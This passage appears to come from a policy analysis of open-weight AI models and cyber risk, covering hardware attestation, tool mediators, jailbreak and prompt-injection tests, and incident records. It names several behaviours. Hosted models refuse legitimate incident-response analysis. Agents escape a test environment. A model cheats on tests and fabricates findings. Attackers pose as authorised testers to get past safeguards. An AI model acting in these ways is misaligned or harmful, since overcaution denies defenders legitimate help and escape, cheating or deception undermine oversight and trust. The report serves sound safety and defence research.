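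Limits based on hardware also weaken over time. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware became about 30% cheaper each year, which would only halve the cost over two years. Most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, including smaller and more efficient models. The same computer can therefore run better models each year.

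Rules for cloud companies would still have some use. The best models will probably keep needing large machines, and a delay of a year or two before similar abilities fit on a home computer could give defenders time to prepare. But a rule based on today's hardware would cover a shrinking share of the dangerous uses.

### Trusted execution and attestation

Hardware could limit operators more directly if part of it were outside their control. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change what is inside. A hospital can use one to process patient records on a rented server without revealing them to the cloud company.

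Attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running in that environment. A developer could combine it with encryption to distribute a model:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file. Anyone can copy it, but nobody can use it without the key.
2. An operator loads an approved program into the trusted environment on their own machine. The program includes any filters or logs that the developer requires.
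3. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. It also signs a random number from the developer, which prevents the operator from reusing an old reply.
4. The developer's server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
5. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this environment can read. The model then runs inside it.

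The operator receives the model's answers without holding readable weights. If the operator removed a filter, the fingerprint would change and the developer's server would withhold the key. This improves on an ordinary sandbox, which the operator can delete.

So far, the technology works best for small models. Gomes cites tests by Dong and Wang, who ran versions of DeepSeek's model in a trusted environment on an Intel processor. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced about 26 tokens a second. But graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast as processors, and most trusted environments did not cover them. In a related study, data travelled unencrypted between the processor and the graphics chip, so someone who controlled the machine might intercept it. NVIDIA has been extending the protection to its accelerators.

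Researchers have also found ways to use unprotected chips. DistilLock, a system Gomes describes, scrambles the weights so that ordinary graphics chips can do most of the calculations, while the trusted environment only authorises them, which takes little computation. Another prototype, Keyfort, can move a running program from one trusted environment to another in 0.7 seconds, but its developers reported that figure for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data. GLM-5.2's weights at 4 bits are more than 20 million times as large. Not all of them would have to move in the same way, but the test provides little evidence about models of that size.

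Ansari estimates that attestation from a secure enclave, another name for a trusted environment, is two or three years away for major commercial providers. A provider that cheats risks its business, but someone running a copy at home can open the machine and probe the chip for months. If even one person extracted the readable weights, they could publish them for everyone. The scheme's security would therefore depend on the weakest type of chip the developer had approved.

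Trusted environments can also interfere with other controls. The isolation that prevents a cloud company from seeing a hospital's records also prevents it from seeing a criminal's model. The company could require attestation that customers are running an approved program, but it would then be deciding in advance which software they may run.

None of this helps once readable weights are public, because an operator who already has them doesn't need the key. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists hardware enclaves, rate limits and monitoring among the protections that users bypass by running the model independently.

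### Chips that enforce rules

A chip could instead enforce limits on whatever software its owner runs. The best-known proposal is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), which Gomes describes, drawing on a 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, which would check how the owner used the chip and enforce rules that an authorised party could update. Depending on the design, that party might be the owner or several governments acting together.

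Many chips could combine their measurements into a statement that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without disclosing the model or its data. Chips without an internet connection could carry a licence that they checked locally. The owner would renew the licence from time to time, and if it expired, the chip would slow down or shut off.

Gomes suggests capping the computing power available to unattested workloads, meaning programs that the chip cannot verify. Such a cap could reach a private copy of a published model such as GLM-5.2 without requiring the chip to recognise it, which is useful because anyone can alter a model's weights and so change its fingerprint. The cap would also slow every legitimate program that nobody had approved. NVIDIA set a modest precedent for restricting what buyers can do with a chip when it added limiters to consumer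 graphics cards to slow cryptocurrency mining.

FlexHEG is still a proposal. Gomes concedes that the full version would mainly go into new chips and that older ones would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees. Early versions may also have to give up some security to support more sophisticated rules. FlexHEG would need very few companies to cooperate, since NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips and TSMC makes them, but those companies would need a reason to sell a product their customers might dislike.

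### Gomes's case for governing hardware

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues that governments should build such controls into hardware instead of limiting who can download models. Gomes, who works for the government of Brazil's Federal District, is partly concerned about countries with few advanced chips. These countries cannot train leading models themselves, so without open weights they would have to send their data to foreign companies.

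He proposes three rules to begin with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only as attested copies, each tied to a particular installation, which would prevent unauthorised duplication.
- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and any that failed to report would lose some of their abilities.

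Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models. This seems to conflict with his second rule, since someone who downloaded a top model could no longer run it on whatever machine they liked.

One proposed answer to the problem of old chips is a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol allowed years of transition, and the harm fell as new products replaced old ones. If all new AI chips followed the rules, the uncontrolled share would shrink in the same way. But damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released, while a single old server can be enough for a serious misuse of AI. Old servers, unlike old refrigerators, can also become more capable over time because they can run better models each year. The comparison works better for large attacks that need thousands of chips.

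Gomes warns that a government able to switch off chips remotely might use that power against critics or commercial rivals, and that even friendly countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could disable. He therefore wants each intervention to need approval from several parties, the records to be independently audited, and the rules to expire unless renewed. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they might also slow the response to a dangerous model.

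In his paper he argues from existing prototypes rather than testing a working system. He thinks adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering. That may be right for controls on new data-centre chips, but the small scale of the prototypes suggests the engineering is also far from finished.

### Encrypted weights are restricted weights

Attestation decides which machines may have readable weights, but its protection against a malicious operator depends on keeping those weights away from people, even though supporters can present it as a way to keep models open while controlling how people use them. Suppose a developer publishes encrypted weights and gives the key only to machines that attest to running an approved filter. If somebody leaks the key, an attacker can decrypt the weights and run the model without the filter, even though attestation still works on every machine that uses it. If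 the key stays secret and the developer's server goes offline, nobody new can run the model.

That combines a weight restriction with a runtime control. An encrypted download is not an open-weight model in the usual sense, because the developer uses a server to control which machines get the key. Casper and colleagues note that people can use and adapt open-weight models widely without centralised control. Just Security makes a related objection to export controls on open models, arguing that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy "the core of open access". A developer could avoid identity checks by giving keys to any approved machine, whoever owned it, but would still decide what the owner could do with the model.

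Gomes's second rule is a mixture of this kind. If only attested installations may run the most capable models, either the developer has to withhold readable weights or the chips have to block them. A cap on unattested workloads would be a runtime substitute for restricting the weights, since everyone could still download and read them, but it would work only if nearly all the hardware that could run the model enforced the cap. It would also restrict what people can do with computers they own, which some defenders of open weights may dislike even more than restrictions on the weights.

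This arrangement may still be better than keeping a model entirely on the developer's servers. A hospital could run a powerful model in its own building, keep its records there and, if the key had already arrived, keep using the model during an internet outage. But it could not inspect the weights, retrain the model freely or continue using it if the developer withdrew approval. Developers could offer this for future models they considered too dangerous to publish openly. It would not restrict access to GLM-5.2, because anyone can already download the readable weights.

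## Controlled tests of safeguards and capabilities

Laboratory tests provide evidence on two terms of the displacement model: d, the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard blocks, and q, the harm a blocked user can still do with a private copy. Much of this work concerns hacking, probably because simulated attacks hurt no one and a computer can check whether they succeeded.

A company that wants to restrain its own agents needs a different kind of test, one that measures how many bad actions a control stops and how much useful work it prevents.

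### AgentWarden's 500 tasks

The open-source agent OpenClaw offers its model at least 15 tools in every session, including a command line, even if the user only wants a summary of a document. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested AgentWarden, a tool mediator they built to narrow this selection. AgentWarden infers the type of task from the user's first message and shows the agent only the tools that such tasks need. A program called the Safety Router then intercepts every tool call before OpenClaw carries it out. The router first applies fixed rules, which take about 0.1 milliseconds and always block certain tools, including the command line and the tool that starts further agents. Unless the tool is known to be safe, a small language model then checks any call the rules allow, which takes roughly one or two seconds.

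Sidik and Rokach gave an agent running a DeepSeek model 400 harmless tasks and 100 adversarial ones. The router blocked 38 of the adversarial tasks, and the model itself refused another 54. The remaining eight got through but produced no dangerous tool calls, so no attack succeeded.

More than half of that 92% came from the model's own refusals, which an operator can lose by retraining the model. The router might have caught many of those 54 tasks if the model had not refused them. A smaller Qwen model with weaker refusals did request the command line, and the router stopped it. An even smaller Qwen model refused almost nothing, and the router alone handled about 75% of the adversarial tasks. That figure is probably the better guide to what mediation adds for a model without refusals, although this test had only 20 tasks, including harmless ones.

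Across the 500 tasks, the router intercepted 447 tool calls and blocked 117 (26.2%). Two thirds of the blocked calls (78) were requests for the command line or attempts to start another agent, which the rules always forbid. Blocking all 78 shows that the rules work, but not that AgentWarden can distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Many coding agents need a command line to test the code they write, so their operators would have to relax the rule and rely more on the small language model.

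That model made more mistakes. It blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, nearly a fifth of all the blocked calls. Sidik and Rokach blame its training data, which had only 273 examples, 95% of them calls that should be blocked. They estimate that a production version would need at least 2,000 to 5,000 balanced examples. They also trained a separate component to learn the smallest useful set of tools for each type of task. In production testing it offered every task the same single tool, a memory search, so AgentWarden fell back on handwritten rules.

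### Attacks that use permitted tools

Sidik and Rokach also tested AgentWarden on AgentDojo, a benchmark from other researchers. It gives an agent ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and plants malicious instructions in the emails and files the agent reads. Sidik and Rokach ran the same agent with and without AgentWarden on 97 tasks and 949 attacks.

| Measure | Without AgentWarden | With AgentWarden |
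|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Attacks that succeed | 90.3% | 88.9% |

AgentWarden required very little work from the user, but it stopped very few attacks. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is about 13 attacks out of 949. In the banking tasks, the success rate was 92.4% with or without AgentWarden.

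The researchers expected a modest result because the malicious text arrives in a tool's output, while AgentWarden checks the agent's requests to tools. An attacker who wants the agent to make a payment or send an email can often use a tool that the task already requires. The manufacturer's agent had the same weakness when it sent the wrong file to an approved partner. A mediator that also checked recipients and amounts, as the airline does with its $400 limit, might stop more of these attacks, but it would need more detailed rules for each task.

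The router can also inspect only the calls that pass through it. When the researchers tried another agent framework, some shell commands ran on the machine without going through the router. They recommend a different configuration and a sandbox such as OpenShell to close this gap. Their test therefore supports using the router and a sandbox together.

A willing operator can also choose a model that is harder to hijack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested one model's resistance to hijacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated workplace and tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, none of which succeeded. It also ran an automated search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the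 closed American models. AgentDojo's 90% is not directly comparable with CAISI's zero because the two tests use different attacks and tasks. Still, the choice of model may matter more against hijacking than a mediator like AgentWarden.

### Refusals and filters

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help a malicious user. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results reflect the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model, not any filters on Z.ai's service. In one test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

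GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on practical work, never refusing any of the ten tasks in which CAISI required it to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Refusing all such work would make the model useless to many defenders. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. This is worse than what CAISI found, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because refusal rates depend heavily on the requests. A developer could honestly report that its model refuses most malicious questions even if the model helps with nearly every task an attacker would need done.

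Z.ai took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would delay the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they add that it can also help defenders.

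Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued publicly that open weights are hard to guard, so it had an interest in this result. However, government tests of similar models also support it. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network.

Claude's perfect score is also limited because it applies to a set of simple attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that those two models resisted most but not all automated attacks, so d can be high for a hosted service without reaching 1.

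Anthropic's comparison does not show why Claude did better. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and also runs filters on its own servers, and the attacks had to get past both. If most of Claude's advantage came from the filters, an equally careful Chinese developer could not have included that protection with the weights, because anyone running a private copy can leave the filters out.

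CAISI notes that operators who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts and left the trained refusals intact, so it regards its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

Anthropic's range of 64% to 100% is most useful to a company that hosts GLM-5.3 for others. It suggests that the company should add its own filters and account checks rather than rely on the model's refusals. These would make the hosted version safer, but a banned customer could still download the same model.

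### How far an open model gets in a simulated attack

How much that banned customer could do depends on the downloaded model's capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI considers 18 of the tasks suitable for a technical person with little security experience, eight for an expert with at least ten years of it, and the rest for people in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

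GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A real attack requires many such skills in the right order, so AISI also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model even then. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking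 skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

A month later, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of their ten.

An attacker with a one-in-ten success rate can improve the odds by trying again. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. This estimate is very rough, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Retrying is also harder in a company than in the simulation, because a failed attempt may alert someone.

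Repeated runs are fairly cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI puts the cost of a run of 100 million tokens, the most it allowed, as follows:

| Model | Weights | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

The differences were similarly large on narrow tasks. On tasks where both models always succeeded, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 in its comparison with V4-Pro, which cost $0.28.

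These are prices for hosted models, whose providers can watch for misuse. Someone who wants privacy has to buy or rent hardware. If the model wrote a tenth of the 100 million tokens and read the rest, the home server that produced six tokens a second would need 19 days just for the writing. Repeating AISI's test privately in a reasonable time would require much better hardware, so rules for cloud companies could still hinder this kind of attack.

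### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

In July, Kimi K3 was still clearly weak at exploiting software flaws. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage of an attack it completes, and the final stage is running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never reached the final stage. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. At that point, withholding the best closed models still kept the important ability to complete such attacks out of private hands.

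*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the GLM-5.3 model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview so capable that it initially gave access only to selected defenders. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. Chance could easily produce that gap in a test this size, so the two models were about equal on this measure.

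The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models of the autumn.

Irregular also found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model reaching some right answers by cheating. A high score may therefore overstate a model's skill unless testers check how it got its answers. This behavior also gives an honest company that uses GLM-5.3 as an agent good reason to sandbox it, even if nobody is trying to attack the company.

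Another test used real software. Browser developers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report of 29 October in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A person who visited a malicious page before updating could be at risk. Developers could reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

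### The gap in months

AISI reports that open models lag four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Other organisations reach similar figures by different methods. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months from a study with 291 tasks, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

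| Tester | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, 291 tasks | Leading open models | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
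| Epoch AI, May | General index | Leading open models since January | 4 months |

Epoch AI's two figures are too rough to establish that open models are further behind in hacking than in other work. Epoch AI made the two estimates five months apart, and CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. It is also unclear whether the lag is still shrinking, since the October estimate is near the top of AISI's range.

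GLM-5.3 closely matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about five months before its September analysis. That seems to suggest a shorter lag than Epoch AI's estimate, but GLM-5.3 may simply be better at exploit development than at most other tasks. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and that training will raise its score less on an index that combines several tests than on a single test of exploits.

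The result does show that, at least in exploit development, an open model had by September repeated the jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those jumps were among the largest AISI had seen, and in July the institute warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat them.

According to AISI, the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. The lag is also the most direct evidence available on the benefit of withholding weights. When Anthropic and OpenAI keep a model closed, they delay when people can run a model with similar abilities on private machines, and in 2026 that delay was often around half a year. It would probably be longer if every developer withheld its strongest models, but no test has measured by how much.

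Users with ordinary hardware wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. A rule that kept the largest open models off rented servers might therefore extend the half-year delay to about a year for people with only ordinary hardware.

The lag is an imperfect guide to q. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters in their capability tests to measure the most each model could do. Customers of the hosted versions get less help than those tests measured. A private copy of a model that is six months behind but never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than the best closed model with its filters on. In that case, q would exceed 1 for some tasks.

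### Simulated networks and real choices

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. UK AISI and CAISI point out that it has no active defenders or defensive software, that the attacker is not penalized for setting off alerts, and that its designers deliberately made it possible to complete. They conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation is closer to a small clinic with old software than to a bank, where a security team might notice the intrusion within the first few steps.

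Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI did little to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Token limits also lower the results. According to The Decoder, when Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. The tests also mostly leave the model to work alone, whereas a human attacker can step in when it gets stuck.

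The fact that a model is capable does not mean anyone will use it for harm. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights.

None of these tests compares a policy of runtime controls with a policy of restricting weights. Anthropic's comes closest because it compares a downloadable model with a hosted one, but the two models also differ in their developer, training and safeguards. A fair comparison would use the same model under both policies. Anyone could download it under the runtime-control policy, with hosting companies monitoring their customers, while only the developer would run it under the restricted-weights policy. Researchers would count every successful attack, including those by people who switched to another model.

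Researchers cannot run that experiment on real criminals, but a small version seems possible. They could hire skilled testers to use a hosted model to attack a simulated network, block some of them partway through, and let them choose whether to try again, switch to a private copy or give up. The share who switched would be a first estimate of r, and their later success would help estimate q. Testers might persist longer than criminals because they face no risk of arrest, or give up sooner because they have less to gain. The experiment also could not estimate s, because every tester would start on the hosted model, while some criminals go straight to a private copy.

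## Records of incidents and misuse

Real attackers risk arrest and choose their own tools, so records of their attacks can fill some of the gaps that laboratory tests leave. These records come from AI providers, victims, security firms and government agencies. A provider can read what an attacker asked its model to do, while a victim sees only the commands that reached its machines. Few investigators see both, so it is often unclear which model an attacker used, let alone whether closed weights or a better filter would have stopped the attack.

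### What providers find on their own services

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on hackers who had used Claude to carry out attacks. According to a summary by Vector Engineering Lab, Claude did 80–90% of the tasks by itself while people mostly supervised. A victim could not have calculated that share, because only the provider and the hackers could read the conversations it depends on.

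The conversations also showed that Claude made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public, as the accountancy body ICAEW noted in its roundup that month. ICAEW also mentions a Google research paper which concluded that existing tools of this kind were still being tested and were not very successful.

Mishcon de Reya's commentary on Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence is less reassuring. Its main finding is that AI seems to have let low-skilled attackers work at the technical level of far more capable ones. API monitoring is probably most useful against the low-skilled group, because they depend on the model for their skill and many would struggle to set up a large private copy after a ban.

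A provider that bans a user rarely learns what that person does next. After the 2025 attacks, Anthropic said it would improve its classifiers to detect such behaviour earlier. Vector Engineering Lab pointed out that the hackers could run GLM-4.6 themselves, an open-weight model it considered about as good as the Claude model they had used, but it had no evidence that they did. The case shows that a provider can uncover a serious campaign on its own service, but it doesn't help to estimate r, the share of blocked users who move to private copies.

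### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had stolen credentials and other data from an Asian government it did not name. A day later, Taiwan confirmed that it had been a target in July (Al-Monitor, 2026). The agents launched 12 waves of attacks in four days, according to a Taipei Times editorial (2026). They broke into at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, and the attackers then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, citing the Financial Times).

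Many reports called this an open-source attack, which is true of the agent software. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator combined two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added software that could coordinate up to eight sub-agents at once. TechRadar wrote that the attack used "eight open-source AI models", probably confusing the eight sub-agents with models. Neither project is a model, and an operator can connect such software to an open or closed model.

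The attackers described the intrusion as an authorised security test to get past the model's safeguards, according to ThreatCluster's *China-Linked Hackers Conduct First Autonomous Cyberattack on Taiwan Using AI*. This suggests that the model, whichever it was, still had safeguards. It might have been a hosted model, or an open-weight model with its trained refusals intact. Someone who had retrained a private copy to accept every request would not have needed the story. The attack is therefore weak evidence about the danger of open weights, though it is good evidence about open agent software.

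SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) gives two accounts of who noticed the attack first. The Financial Times credited Dream, while the ministry said its own monitoring units had spotted unusual activity in July. Dream's evidence came from an archive of 1,395 files. In both accounts, the people who found the attack were defending networks or studying attackers, rather than screening requests for a model provider. The government responded with new protective guidelines and closer monitoring of its agencies.

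The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Their internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which led researchers to suspect a connection to China, but Dream did not name a group and the ministry did not disclose where the attack came from.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, which shows that containment can fail even when the operator is expert and willing to enforce it. The agents were active there from 11 July until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's monitoring worked faster than OpenAI's.

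Detection could have been even faster. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and connections between several alerts revealed the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that staff did not make these connections during the attack because the system had given the alerts too low a priority. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

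The company then had to find out what the agents had done. Its log contained more than 17,000 actions, too many for people to read in a reasonable time, so the staff wanted AI agents to analyse it. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

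The staff turned to GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own servers. With its help they:

- rebuilt the order of events;
- decoded the attack programs;
- listed the credentials that the agents had touched;
- collected traces that would help identify the same attacker elsewhere;
- separated real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also kept the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company.

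NVIDIA cited this case when it launched its alliance, writing that GLM-5.2 helped to "contain the intrusion". That goes slightly beyond Hugging Face's account, in which the model helped with the analysis. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

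The refusals were false alarms, and they were especially harmful because they came while the company was dealing with an emergency. Vetted access, arranged beforehand, might have prevented them, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside provider. Open weights solved both problems. This does not mean that every new model has to be open immediately. GLM-5.2 was only a month old, and under a rule that delayed open releases by six months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model, perhaps with worse results.

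### Warnings from British and American agencies

On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Software makers were already fixing many more flaws than before, including over a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

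Three weeks later the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, because attackers may have been using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and victims often discover and report a break-in weeks after it happens.

These attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are hacking harnesses that security testers originally built to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks attacks have become faster and cheaper largely because people can combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

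Open models and illegal resellers weaken different controls. Users can run a private copy of an open model beyond any provider's monitoring, while an illegal reseller's customers use a hosted model through another person's account. The provider can close that account, but it first has to recognise that many strangers are using it. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a black market would emerge in which criminals host open models for other criminals. These hosts would have no wish to monitor their customers, so API monitoring would fail even though the customers were not running the model themselves.

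The framework that most concerned both governments was ARTEX, an open-source program released in July. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. By 24 November, a count had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) had first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and publicity may have attracted new users. Still, removing the original did not stop copies from spreading, and a developer who withdrew published weights would face the same problem.

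Microsoft said that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an attack through the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. If a provider's staff reviewed flagged conversations the next morning, a ban would come too late to prevent such a break-in. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a Chinese group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them.

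The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a broader warning about such frameworks on 5 December. In the second, which also covered attacks on law enforcement, the FBI said the campaigns had been running since at least October. Faisal (2026) reports in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* that the bureau published 102 internet addresses connected with the campaigns. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau announced no arrests and did not identify victims or attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not say how many, or how many attackers got in.

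Most of the useful controls in these accounts belong to the targets. The NCSC found that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions may be quieter. It also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, since the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. That is little help to a small clinic that has neglected these basics for years and used to escape attack because human attackers had no time for it.

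### The disagreement over GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues warned about GLM-5.3 on 29 September. They argued that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start. Trusted partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which performed about as well at building exploits, was now available to anyone.

In a post that Blanco dates to 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks in that case, but an acceleration rather than a new level of risk. In his view, people who warned about open weights had made a testable and probably wrong prediction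 that current models would cripple computer infrastructure.

A rush of announcements about critical software flaws followed later that month, which some people called Black October. Lambert (2026) returned to his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous and noted that he is not a security expert. He also conceded that "fine" undersells the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period, because the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works.

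Lambert's main remaining argument is that a flaw does little harm by itself. For example, an attacker using the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would still have to get people to visit a malicious page. He also sees a large difference between technology companies working extra hard on security and public infrastructure failing.

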